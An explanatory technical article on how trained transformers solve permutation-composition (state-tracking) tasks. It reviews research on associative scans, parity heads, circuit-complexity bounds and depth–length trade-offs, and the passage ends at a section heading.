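# How Trained Transformers Compose Permutations: the Associative Scan and the Parity-First Scan

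## Permutation composition as a test of state tracking

State tracking is the task of working out how things stand after a series of changes, such as who holds which coin in a story, what a variable contains after twenty lines of code, or where the chess pieces are after a list of moves. Language models can do this at least some of the time, but ordinary text makes it hard to study how, because a model can often guess the right answer from surface clues. Researchers therefore use a simpler task, in which a model is given a row of objects and a list of reshufflings and must work out the final order. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on this task and then examined the trained networks to find out what procedure they had learned.

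### Permutations and parity

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects. Li and colleagues write one as a string of digits, where the first digit gives the new position of the first object, the second digit gives the new position of the second object, and so on. For example, 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the other three in place, so it turns ABCDE into DBCAE. The set of all 6 permutations of three objects is called S3, and the set of all 120 permutations of five objects is called S5.

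Composing two permutations means applying one and then the other. For example, 42315 turns ABCDE into DBCAE. Applying 12534 next leaves the first two letters in place and moves the third to fifth place, the fourth to third, and the fifth to fourth, which gives DBAEC. The single permutation 32514 also turns ABCDE into DBAEC, so it is the product of the two. Textbooks usually write the later permutation on the left, but a language model processes its input from left to right, so Li and colleagues write $a_0a_1$ for "first $a_0$, then $a_1$".

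The order of composition matters, since 12534 followed by 42315 gives a different row, EBDAC. But composition is associative, which means that the grouping doesn't affect the result. Suppose the example is extended with a third permutation, 21345, which exchanges the first two places. The result is BDAEC whether one composes the first two permutations and then applies the third, or composes the last two into 21534 and applies that after 42315. Associativity allows a network to compose separate stretches of a sequence in parallel and join the results later. S3 and S5 are groups, which means that composition is associative and always gives another permutation in the set, that one permutation does nothing (the identity, 12345 for five objects), and that every permutation has an inverse that undoes it.

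A swap is a permutation that exchanges two objects and leaves the rest where they are. Every permutation is a product of swaps, usually in many different ways, but for a given permutation the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. That is its parity. In the example, 42315 is one swap and so is odd. The permutation 12534 moves three objects round in a cycle, which takes two swaps, so it is even. Their product 32514 moves four objects round in a cycle (first place to third, third to fifth, fifth to fourth, fourth to first), which takes three swaps, and it is odd. An odd and an even permutation had to give an odd one. If $\epsilon$ is 0 for even permutations and 1 for odd ones, then

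$$\epsilon(a_0a_1\cdots a_t) = \epsilon(a_0)+\epsilon(a_1)+\cdots+\epsilon(a_t) \mod 2.$$

The right-hand side is a sum, so the order of the permutations does not matter, and the parity of a long product can be found by counting the odd permutations in it. Parity is therefore much easier to compute than the product itself. Knowing it rules out half of the candidate answers, because half of the permutations in S3 and in S5 are even. This raises the chance of guessing a product correctly from one in six to one in three in S3, and from one in 120 to one in 60 in S5. The 60 even permutations of five objects form a group, A5, because composing two even permutations always gives an even one.

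### The word problem

The word problem for a group is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements, called a "word." Each permutation in the input sequence is an action, $a_t$. The state at position $t$ is the product of all the actions up to and including that one, $s_t = a_0a_1\cdots a_t$. It can also be pictured as the order of the objects after those actions.

Many tasks that look nothing like algebra have this form. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe any world with finitely many configurations this way. Each update is an element of a monoid, an algebraic structure like a group except that updates need not be reversible, and the final configuration follows from the product of the updates. For a single light switch, which is about the simplest case, the updates are "leave it" and "flip it", and the word problem is to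 tell whether the number of flips is odd. If a text describes a series of swaps among five balls, finding where ball 5 ends up is the word problem of S5. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, uses a version in which five people keep swapping rooms. Merrill and colleagues also give a sequence of twelve chess moves that exchanges two pieces on the back rank. Half of the moves are idle king steps that pass the turn. A list of chess moves can therefore encode any product in S5.

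These examples show that permutations are common, but the stronger reason for using S5 is a 1986 theorem by the computer scientist David Barrington. It shows that a family of computations can be rewritten as products of permutations of five objects. This family includes evaluating Boolean formulas and simulating finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states that read a string symbol by symbol).

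### Why five objects

This family is a complexity class, defined using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. TC0 is the class that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when they may also use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Barrington showed that the word problem of S5 is complete for NC1, which means that it is in NC1 and that a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into it.

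The translation represents "x is true" by 23451 and "y is true" by 31524, and represents either being false by the identity. To compute "x and y", it composes four permutations in order: the one for x, the one for y, the inverse of the one for x, and the inverse of the one for y. If either variable is false, its permutation and inverse are both the identity and the other two cancel, so the product is the identity. If both are true, the product of 23451, 31524, 51234 and 24153 is 35214. Like the permutations for x and y, 35214 moves all five objects round in a single cycle. Relabelling the places turns any such cycle into any other, so the result can be used as an input to the same construction. Negation takes only one extra multiplication. Each level of a formula makes the sequence about four times longer, so a formula of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length.

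With fewer objects, the trick stops working after a few levels. In a group where order does not matter, "x, y, undo x, undo y" always cancels. In S3, the four-step product does not always cancel at the first level, but it is always a rotation of the three objects. Rotations commute with each other, so everything cancels at the second level. With four objects, everything cancels at the third level. Groups in which everything cancels after some fixed number of levels are called solvable, and they can be broken down into commutative pieces. S3 has two such pieces, parity and rotation. Barrington's theorem covers every finite group that is not solvable.

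In their appendix, Li and colleagues sketch an algorithm that shows S3 is easier. Every element of S3 is a number of rotations followed by either nothing or one fixed swap. Moving a swap past a rotation reverses the rotation, so if $a$ is the swap and $b$ is the rotation, $ab = b^{-1}a$. (The appendix prints $ab = ba^{-1}$, which puts the inverse on the wrong letter. A swap is its own inverse, so the printed relation would make the two commute.) We can therefore move all the swaps in a product to the end and collect the rotations at the front. Only the parity of the number of swaps matters. The rotations reduce to a count modulo 3, where each rotation is added if the number of swaps before it is even and subtracted if it is odd. Threshold gates can do both counts in constant depth, so the word problem of S3 is in TC0.

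Parity is a commutative piece of S5 as well. Splitting it off leaves A5, which has no commutative pieces. A5 is the smallest non-solvable permutation group, though Li and colleagues describe S5 that way, and Merrill and colleagues chose A5 for their own experiments. The trick above uses only even permutations, so a network that has found the parity of a product in S5 has halved the number of candidates but still has to solve a problem that is complete for NC1.

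This separates S3 from S5 only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, which nobody had proved as of November 2026. Lee calls their separation the "standard conjecture", and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), a paper from the same month, states it as an assumption. The question is far from settled. In an April talk, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) still listed as a big open problem whether TC0 might contain even NEXP, the vastly larger class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judges that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

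Completeness also concerns the hardest cases, so a model that tracks a conversation may not use the method it would use for S5. Li and colleagues leave that question open. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* suggests that problems of intermediate difficulty may be more typical of what people ask of language models. S5 provides a clean task whose worst-case difficulty is known, and S3 provides an easier task of the same form, with a shortcut that S5 probably lacks.

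### What a transformer has to work with

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, here one per action, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at every position. The network is a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. The running total of what the layers have added is called the residual stream. Li and colleagues write $h_{t,l}$ for the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$. At the last layer, the network converts the vector at position $t$ into a probability for each possible state.

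Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head at position $t$ gives every position it can see a weight, the weights adding up to 1, and fetches the weighted average of what those positions have to offer:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j\le t} \text{softmax}_j(q_t\cdot k_j)\, v_j.$$

Here $q_t$ (the query), $k_j$ (the key) and $v_j$ (the value) are vectors that the head computes from the residual stream, and the softmax function turns the scores $q_t\cdot k_j$ into weights. The other component, the feedforward block, can transform the information that attention has gathered at a position, but it cannot read from other positions.

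The condition $j\le t$ is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. This fits the task, since $s_t$ doesn't depend on any action after $a_t$. The number of layers is a tighter constraint, because what position $t-1$ has computed by layer $l$ can reach position $t$ no earlier than layer $l+1$. A network that multiplied in one more action per layer would need about a hundred layers for a hundred actions. Pythia-160M, the model that Li and colleagues mostly use, has twelve, so it has to do much of the multiplication in parallel.

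William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed earlier that transformers with a fixed number of layers, and precision that grows logarithmically with input length, are in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer solves the word problem of S5 at every length. Lee points out that such a bound does not explain errors on any particular finite test. It does not rule out success on one either, because a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length can solve the problem, and the base-2 logarithm of 100 is less than 7. Twelve layers could therefore be enough for an exact solution on sequences of a hundred actions, in S5 as well as in S3. The theory does not show whether training finds an exact solution, or which one.

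### The training set-up

Li and colleagues generated 1 million distinct sequences of 100 permutations for each of the two groups, used 90% for training and kept 10% for analysis. The network receives the actions and has to give the state at every position, so a single sequence poses a hundred questions, from the trivial $s_0 = a_0$ to the product of all hundred. The training loss adds up the penalties for all of them:

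$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=0}^{99}\log p(s_t\mid a_0\ldots a_t).$$

The network has to compute each state from the actions alone, in one pass through its layers, because its answers are not fed back as input. A model that writes out its reasoning has an easier task, since it can look up its own answer for $s_{t-1}$ and multiply it by $a_t$, one step at a time. Memorization works only for short sequences, because S5 allows just 14,400 different pairs of opening actions but about $10^{208}$ sequences of length 100.

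The default model, Pythia-160M, belongs to a family of openly available language models and has about 160 million parameters. It was pretrained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Li and colleagues then trained it on the permutation task for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), or about 140,000 updates, using the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 128. They used the same settings for other models, including GPT-2 and networks with random starting weights, except that models above 700 million parameters used a lower-precision number format.

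Some of the trained networks behave as if they follow what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. In this algorithm, each layer multiplies the products of two neighbouring stretches of the sequence, so each new product covers a stretch twice as long. The others match a parity-associative algorithm, which computes the parity of the state in the early layers and the remaining information by a similar doubling procedure.

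## How an associative scan composes permutations layer by layer

The associative algorithm never works out one state from the previous one. Every position in the sequence starts with its own action. In each round it multiplies the permutation it holds by the one that an earlier position holds, and the distance between the two positions doubles from one round to the next. Li and colleagues write this as a rule for the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, with one round per layer for simplicity:

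$$h_{t,0}=a_t,\qquad h_{t,l}=h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\;h_{t,\,l-1}.$$

In round 1, position $t$ takes in the action one place back and then holds $a_{t-1}a_t$. In round 2 it takes in the pair from two places back, $a_{t-3}a_{t-2}$, and then holds a product of four actions. The same step works every time. If each position holds the product of the last $2^{l-1}$ actions, then the product of the $2^{l-1}$ actions before those is exactly $2^{l-1}$ places back. The two stretches meet with no gap or overlap, so their product covers twice as much:

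$$h_{t,l}=a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t.$$

The rule relies on associativity but not commutativity, because it always puts the factor from the earlier position on the left, which keeps the actions in order.

### Eight actions in three rounds

The table shows the rule applied to eight actions in S3. Each bold entry is the state at its position, which is the product of all the actions up to that position.

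| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | **213** | 132 | 231 | 132 | 231 | 312 | 213 | 321 |
| After round 1 | **213** | **312** | 213 | 321 | 213 | 123 | 321 | 231 |
| After round 2 | **213** | **312** | **123** | **132** | 123 | 321 | 231 | 231 |
| After round 3 | **213** | **312** | **123** | **132** | **213** | **132** | **231** | **213** |

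In round 1, for example, the entry at position 3 is 231 multiplied by 132. The first permutation moves the first object to second place, and the second permutation moves it from there to third. The second object goes to third place and then to second, and the third object goes to first place and stays there. The product is 321.

Position 7 starts with 321. In round 1 it combines this with 213 from position 6 and gets 231. In round 2 it combines 231 with the product at position 5, which is the identity, so it still has 231. In round 3 it combines 231 with 132 from position 3 and gets 213. Multiplying the eight actions one at a time, starting from the left, gives the same answer, and the successive products are the entries of the bottom row.

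After two rounds, position 7 holds 231, the rearrangement that the last four actions produce regardless of what came before them. It is neither an estimate of the current state nor an earlier state. If the first four actions are random, all six states at position 7 are still equally likely, even once the last four actions are known to multiply to 231. A position in the associative algorithm therefore has no information about its state until the final round, when the full state is computed.

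The full calculation for position 7 is $((a_0a_1)(a_2a_3))((a_4a_5)(a_6a_7))$, a tree with the eight actions as its leaves. Every other position has its own tree, and the trees share branches. For example, the 132 at position 3 after round 2 is both the state $s_3$ and the left half of $s_7$. Even with this sharing, the table takes 17 multiplications, while multiplying from left to right would take 7. For 100 actions, the counts are 573 and 99. The extra multiplications add no computation for a transformer, because it runs its feedforward block at every position in every layer anyway.

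### Near the start of the sequence

Early positions run out of earlier actions to include. In round 2, position 2 combines its product with the action at position 0, which completes its product, $a_0(a_1a_2)$. In round 3 it would need the product at position −2, which does not exist. The simplest fix is to put the identity at every position before the start, so that the same rule applies everywhere.

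Li and colleagues instead have each position stop multiplying and copy its product forward. In their pseudocode, position $t$ multiplies as long as $l\le\log(t+1)$, but that bound needs rounding up. For position 4 the logarithm is about 2.3, so under the printed condition position 4 stops after two rounds, when it holds $a_1a_2a_3a_4$ but not $a_0$. They also fill the negative positions with copies of the vector at position 0. Using those copies would multiply $a_0$ in more than once, but the stopping condition keeps them out of every product.

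Position $t$ needs $\lceil\log_2(t+1)\rceil$ rounds. A sequence of 100 actions needs 7, because 100 lies between 64 and 128. The first six rounds compute the states at the first 64 positions, and the seventh computes the other 36.

### What attention and the feedforward block have to do

In each round, attention has to fetch a permutation from a fixed distance, which starts at 1 and doubles until it reaches 64. A head's attention pattern depends only on position, not on which permutations are in the sequence. The head also has to put nearly all its weight on one position, because the average of two permutations' vectors does not represent their product.

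The feedforward block has to multiply the fetched permutation by the one already at the position. The most direct way is to memorize the group's multiplication table, which has 36 entries for S3 and 14,400 for S5. The same table works in every round, because a product of permutations is also a permutation in the group. But the layers of an ordinary transformer have separate weights, so training has to build the table again in each layer that multiplies. The block's input must also distinguish which factor came first. If attention added the fetched vector unchanged to the one already there, 213 followed by 132 would look the same as 132 followed by 213, although the products are 312 and 231. The network therefore has to write the fetched permutation into a different part of the vector.

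In GPT-2, the feedforward block receives what the attention heads in the same layer have just fetched, so one layer can do a whole round. Pythia, as Li and colleagues note, runs the two components in parallel, so its feedforward block receives a fetched permutation only in the next layer. Each round therefore takes two layers, one to fetch and one to multiply, and the twelve layers of Pythia-160M allow six rounds, enough for 64 actions. A Pythia model that handles 100 actions has to use fewer layers than this scheme requires, perhaps by joining three or four stretches at once. The recurrence is best read as an outline of such a network's computation rather than an exact account of what each layer does.

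### From parallel computers to transformers

Hillis and Steele described the associative scan in 1986 as a way for parallel computers to find all the running totals of a list, and it works for any associative operation. For example, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes a network that computes the parity of pairs of bits in its first layer, of groups of four in its second, and so on for $\log_2 n$ layers.

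Designers of recurrent networks, which update a hidden state one input at a time, use a version of the scan to speed up training. If each update has the form $h\mapsto ah+b$, two successive updates combine into one of the same form, so a computer can combine them in a tree. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) uses a variant by Guy Blelloch whose total work grows linearly with sequence length and whose number of successive steps grows logarithmically. *Symmetry in Time* (2026) notes that a parallel scan needs multiplication to be associative but not necessarily commutative, so it can also compose permutations. A transformer would have to learn the scan, which a programmer writes in these recurrent models.

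*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are transformer weights that implement the associative scan. The theorem covers any system with a finite set $Q$ of configurations in which each input is a function from $Q$ to $Q$. A transformer with $\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ layers and two attention heads per layer can track such a system exactly over $T$ inputs. For 100 actions that is 7 layers, the same as the number of rounds in the recurrence.

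The proof represents each function as a list of its values. For permutations of five objects, this is the digit notation, so 42315 becomes the list 4, 2, 3, 1, 5. One head copies the list at the current position into one half of the vector, and a second head copies the list from $2^{l-1}$ positions earlier into the other half. The feedforward block then composes the two lists entry by entry. To multiply 42315 by 12534, it reads the first entry of the earlier list, which is 4, and outputs the fourth entry of the later list, which is 3. The other four digits are found the same way, giving 32514. For five objects, the block uses 105 hidden units in its first layer, so a network does not have to store all 14,400 products separately.

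Each position is represented as a point on a circle, and the heads find the position $2^{l-1}$ places back by rotating through a fixed angle. In a network built for 128 inputs, looking back 64 places is a quarter turn. Multiplying the attention scores by a large number then puts almost all of the weight on that position. To handle the start of the sequence, Liu and colleagues add $T$ padding positions that each hold the function "go to the starting configuration." Once a product includes one of these functions, nothing earlier can change it, so later layers leave finished positions unchanged.

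The proof changes the architecture by removing the residual stream, so that each layer replaces the vectors instead of adding to them, and by supplying the circular position codes again at every layer. The angles and the multiplier depend on $T$, so a network built for 128 inputs is wrong for 256.

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers shaped like GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on sequences of 100 inputs from 19 such systems. For each system, including A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. Non-commutative groups needed deeper networks, and training was unstable, with accuracy sometimes falling after it had risen. The results show that a scan fits inside a transformer and that training can solve the task, but Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the trained networks use the scan constructed in their proof.

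### One set of weights for every length

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removed the special assumptions. Its transformer keeps the residual stream and needs no special position codes, as long as it can tell the first token from the rest. For an input of length $n$, it repeats one block of 8 layers $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ times and then applies 9 final layers, so the same weights work at any length. The theorem is about recognizing regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata accept, but the proof reduces this to multiplying a sequence of elements of a finite monoid.

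It uses a single tree instead of a scan at every position. Every token starts active. In each round, each active token fetches the product held by the previous active token and puts it to the left of its own, and then every second active token becomes inactive. After three rounds, only every eighth token is still active, and each holds the product of eight actions. An end marker combines the products left over from the halving. For 100 actions, these are the products of the first 64, the next 32 and the last 4.

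Most of the block's 8 layers do bookkeeping. Whether a token drops out depends on whether its rank among the active tokens is odd or even, and the general method for finding remainders takes 7 layers. A layer also cannot overwrite an old product in the residual stream, so it has to add the new product and subtract the old one. Otherwise the old product would interfere with the next repetition.

For 100 actions this comes to 65 layers. If the layers may have different weights, much of the bookkeeping is unnecessary and $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ layers are enough, which is 33 for 100 actions. Both numbers are well above Liu and colleagues' 7 layers and Pythia-160M's 12. Pythia may still be deep enough, because these are the layer counts of particular designs, not lower bounds. The tree also produces only the final product, whereas Li and colleagues' models must give the state at every position.

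### Why a tree saves width

The layers of a tree buy something specific, and Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, show what it is by looking at networks that have almost no depth. A two-layer network without attention receives all $k$ group elements at once and has to output their product. Each of its hidden neurons computes a function of a weighted sum of the inputs. The task needs products of inputs, and powers of sums contain many unwanted terms. For two numbers the unwanted terms are easy to cancel:

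$$z_1z_2=\tfrac14\left[(z_1+z_2)^2-(z_1-z_2)^2\right].$$

For $k$ numbers, the corresponding identity of Marchetti and colleagues runs over all $2^k$ choices of plus and minus signs. Their general formula for a sufficient width is

$$(k+1)\,2^k\sum_\rho n_\rho^{\,k+1},$$

where the sum runs over the group's basic matrix representations apart from the trivial one, counting complex-conjugate pairs once, and $n_\rho$ is the size of the matrices. S3 has two, of sizes 1 and 2. Two actions therefore need at most 108 hidden neurons, four need 2,640, and eight need almost 1.2 million. Marchetti and colleagues prove that no cleverer arrangement avoids the exponential factor in general. They also trained 2,205 two-layer networks on cyclic groups, where the elements are rotations and order does not matter, and the width needed for near-perfect learning grew with sequence length much as the formula predicts.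 Narrower networks sometimes did well by finding partial solutions.

A deeper network can avoid this exponential growth by multiplying only two elements at a time. Marchetti and colleagues construct one that combines neighbours in a balanced tree with $\log_2 k$ levels. Each merge needs a width on the order of $|G|^{3/2}$, where $|G|$ is the size of the group. For S5 that is roughly 1,300, up to a constant factor, regardless of sequence length. The first level contains $k/2$ separate merges, so the size of the whole network grows in proportion to the sequence length.

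They constructed this tree by hand and did not show that gradient descent finds it. Their theory of training, including the order in which a network learns the features of a group, covers only the two-layer case. The result explains why a network that learned a tree would need far fewer neurons. This is a reason to expect trees in trained networks, but it is not evidence that they are there.

### How much depth trained networks need on A5

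Merrill and Sabharwal measured the trade between depth and length in trained networks. They used A5, where parity gives no help. One series of transformers had 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 or 24 layers, all 512 wide, with three to eight runs per depth. Each network had to give the running product at every position. For each depth they took the best run and recorded the largest position at which its accuracy was still at least 95%. A straight line fits the results well, with $r^2=0.93$:

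$$d=4.8\log_2 n-15.8,$$

where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the length that the network can handle. Doubling the length costs about five layers. The line runs from about 23 actions at 6 layers to about 310 at 24.

Extra width helps much less. In a second series, with 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, the fitted relation is $n=7.2\log_2 w-41.7$, so doubling the width adds about seven actions. If that trend continued, a 6-layer network would need a width of more than 800,000 to reach 100 actions. This agrees with the general lesson from Marchetti and colleagues, although their theorem concerns a different kind of network.

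Merrill and Sabharwal point out that 4.8 layers per doubling lies between the 4 and the 8 of their two constructions, and they conclude that the networks learned something of comparable efficiency, perhaps a little wasteful. Although the slopes are similar, the trained networks handled about 300 actions with 24 layers, while the 4-layers-per-doubling construction covers only 16. Any tree-like method would produce logarithmic growth, so the fit supports a tree of some kind but is little evidence for which one, and they did not look inside the networks. The fit also uses the best run at each depth, so it shows what training can achieve rather than what it usually does.

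Merrill and Sabharwal found that networks trained directly on long A5 sequences did not learn. They suspect that while a network gets the early positions wrong, the later positions add mostly noise to the updates. They therefore started with sequences of length 2 and kept doubling the length up to 128 or 512. This schedule suits a scan because each doubling requires just one more round, and the network still uses everything it has already learned.

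However, Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained on full sequences of 100 actions from the start and got accurate networks on S5. Merrill and Sabharwal's line gives about 55 actions for 12 layers, while the twelve-layer Pythia models come close to 100 on S5, which is at least as hard. The line describes one training recipe, and other recipes handle longer sequences with the same number of layers.

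### How many elements one pass can multiply

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) took a similar measurement with shallower networks. They trained transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers on A5, without a curriculum and with the running product as the target at every position. For each network, they found the longest opening stretch in which every position had at least 90% accuracy. The right-hand column of the table gives the reach of a scan that joins exactly two stretches in each layer.

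| Layers | Elements tracked on A5 | Scan with one two-way merge per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 |
| 8 | about 110 | 256 |

The 2-layer and 4-layer networks beat the plain scan. Two layers could reach eight elements if each layer joined about three stretches instead of two. The architecture allows this, because each layer has eight heads and can fetch from several places at once. A three-way multiplication table for A5 has 216,000 entries, which is a lot to memorize, but a feedforward block could exploit patterns in the group instead. He and colleagues did not examine how their networks multiply, so this is one possible explanation. It fits the Pythia models, which also seem to need merges of more than two stretches.

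Additional layers then help less. Going from 2 layers to 4 doubles the sequence length almost twice, at about one layer per doubling, while going from 4 to 8 takes about two layers per doubling. The deeper networks of Merrill and Sabharwal needed nearly five. The 8-layer figure of 110 may be too low, however, because it is close to the 128-element limit that He and colleagues set for the comparison. They set that limit because at 256 elements their training budget was too small even for commutative groups.

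Another experiment by He and colleagues shows how much depends on the training targets. They trained 4-layer networks to write out intermediate products before answering, a form of chain of thought. Networks that wrote every running product solved the task perfectly, while those that wrote only every second product, or fewer, stayed at the guessing rate of one in 60. They conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input. But a chain with every second product does grow with the input, and each step only requires multiplying the last product by two new elements. A 4-layer network can track about 30 elements in one pass, so the obstacle is more likely to be training than depth. In the same study, networks trained only on the final answer learned nothing on any of the four groups, not even on the cyclic group of 60 elements with sequences of eight.

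This supports Merrill and Sabharwal's suspicion about noise from late positions. A network can first learn the products of two or three actions and then build longer products from them, provided that training rewards it for the short ones, as the loss used by Li and colleagues does.

### Trees in the attention of trained models

All of this shows that a scan is possible, efficient and roughly in line with how depth and length trade off. To see whether trained models actually fetch from doubling distances, Li and colleagues drew graphs of the attention in an AA model, a trained network whose other measurements match the associative algorithm. Each node is a position at a layer. An edge means that a position at one layer attends to a position at the layer below. Attention gives some weight to almost every pair of positions, so they kept an edge only if it passed three tests:

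- at least one head gives it a weight above 0.95;
- the source is among the three positions to which the receiving position attends most;
- the receiving position is among the ten that attend most to the source.

They then discarded everything that does not connect to the last position at the last layer, where the model gives the final state. The graphs for three example inputs look like trees. Higher layers draw on wider stretches of the sequence, and their nodes lie further apart, as the recurrence predicts.

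Some of that tree-like appearance comes from the filter. The second test allows at most three edges into any node, and a graph with few edges per node, traced back from a single end point, tends to branch like a tree whatever the model is doing. The first test removes every head that spreads its attention, so a head that counted something by averaging over many positions would not appear in the graph. The growing distance between nodes is better evidence, because none of the three tests favours long edges in higher layers. But Li and colleagues report only that the distances grow, not that they are 1, 2, 4 and so on. They also don't measure how tree-like a graph is or provide a matching graph for a model that uses the other mechanism.

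Some edges in the trees are redundant, and some cross. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap, some of which serve the predictions at earlier positions. In the exact recurrence, keeping only the edges that lead to the last position should leave a single tree. Each action reaches that position by only one route, because each distance can be written as a sum of different powers of two in only one way. If the extra edges affect the answer, the model is doing something beyond the textbook scan, such as grouping the same actions in two different ways or joining more than two stretches in a layer. Attention weights alone cannot show whether the extra edges affect the answer, because a head can attend strongly to a position without fetching anything the network later uses.

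## How parity is computed in the early layers

The parity-associative algorithm first computes parity, which doesn't require a tree. Parity depends only on the number of odd actions, so a network can count them all at once. In the scan example, five of the eight actions are odd, so the final state is odd. One attention layer can collect that count at position 7 and the counts for all shorter prefixes at earlier positions.

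### Counting with attention and a feedforward block

In the basic method given by Liu and colleagues, attention adds up the inputs and the feedforward block determines whether the sum is odd. Chiang and Cholak (2022), however, point out in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that attention always averages. Suppose a head in a causal transformer attends evenly to all the positions it can see, reading 1 from each odd action and 0 from each even one. If $m$ of the actions so far are odd, the head outputs the fraction $m/(t+1)$ at position $t$ instead of the count $m$.

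The network also needs $1/(t+1)$, because the fraction alone does not determine the parity. The first two actions in the example are both odd, so the fraction is 1 at positions 0 and 1, but $s_0$ is odd and $s_1$ is even. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the strings 10 and 1100 as a similar case. The network can get $1/(t+1)$ by spreading attention evenly and averaging a value that is 1 at a start token and 0 everywhere else. Chiang and Cholak use this trick, as does *Counting Like Transformers* (2024).

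The feedforward block then has to compute a function that alternates as the count goes up. A hidden unit of the common ReLU type outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph has a single bend. If $(x)_+$ stands for this operation, the function

$$g(m)=-1+2m-4(m-1)_++4(m-2)_+-4(m-3)_++\cdots$$

is −1 when $m$ is even and 1 when $m$ is odd. Each bracket takes one hidden unit. Because the inputs are $m/(t+1)$ and $1/(t+1)$, the result comes out divided by $t+1$. This makes it smaller but leaves its sign correct.

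Zhu and Chiang (2026) prove in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* that a one-layer network cannot compute parity with many fewer units. The output has to cross zero $n$ times as the count goes from 0 to $n$. The graph must bend between each pair of neighbouring crossings, because a straight line cannot return to zero after crossing it. Each bend requires a hidden unit, so the network needs at least $n-1$ of them, or 99 for a hundred actions. Pythia-160M is wide enough for this length, since each of its feedforward blocks has 3,072 units. The whole calculation takes two of Pythia's layers, as does a round of the scan.

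Transformers trained on parity itself seem to count the 1s. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on strings in which each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, then changed the proportion. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and it was poor for counts of 1s that were rare in training. A learned zigzag should fail this way, because training does not determine its bends at counts that rarely occur. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that can flip a stored bit at each step, kept perfect accuracy.

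### Parity heads

The trained PAA models contain heads that attend mostly to odd actions, unlike the evenly spread head above. Li and colleagues call these parity heads and found them by comparing each head's average attention weight on odd actions with its average on even actions. A head passes at a given sequence length if the odd average is higher by more than a margin based on a 95% confidence interval. The parity head score is the percentage of lengths at which the head passes, from 5 to 80 actions in S3 and from 5 to 50 in S5. The table gives the three highest-scoring heads for each type of model, averaged over 100 examples, with standard deviations. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

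| Model | Layer | Head | Parity head score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, PAA | 1 | 1 | 90.1% ± 3.0 |
| S3, PAA | 1 | 4 | 86.4% ± 8.2 |
| S3, PAA | 0 | 5 | 67.1% ± 5.1 |
| S5, PAA | 3 | 3 | 83.6% ± 9.6 |
| S5, PAA | 3 | 2 | 80.6% ± 6.2 |
| S5, PAA | 2 | 6 | 50.3% ± 22.4 |
| S3, AA | 0 | 4 | 3.3% ± 4.5 |
| S3, AA | 2 | 7 | 3.0% ± 6.1 |
| S3, AA | 11 | 0 | 2.0% ± 4.0 |
| S5, AA | 0 | 7 | 5.9% ± 8.2 |
| S5, AA | 0 | 3 | 3.8% ± 5.4 |
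| S5, AA | 0 | 0 | 3.2% ± 4.3 |

The gap between the two types of model is large. A head that ignores parity should pass at a few percent of lengths by chance, and even the best heads in the AA models do no better than that. The parity heads are in the first four layers, which fits the patching and probing results that place the parity computation around layers 2 to 5.

Some parity heads cover only part of the sequence. In the S3 model, head 4 responds to odd actions late in the sequence, and head 5 to those near the middle. (Li and colleagues list head 5 in layer 1 in their text but in layer 0 in their table.) A network could add up partial counts from several such heads, or find the parity of each part and combine the results. Li and colleagues do not say whether the heads' ranges together cover the whole sequence.

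The score measures only how often a head prefers odd actions, not how strongly, although the example heatmaps show attention almost exclusively on odd actions. It also doesn't detect the simplest counting head, which attends uniformly and distinguishes odd from even actions in the information it retrieves. The AA models' low scores therefore show that they lack parity heads, but they may still have counting heads.

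As with the trees in AA models, the attention weights alone do not establish what the heads are for. A head that picks out odd actions could be helping to compute the rest of the permutation, since in S3 each swap reverses the direction of the rotations that follow it. A more direct test would be to switch off the parity heads and check whether the model's answers still have the correct parity, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

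### How a parity head could pass on a count

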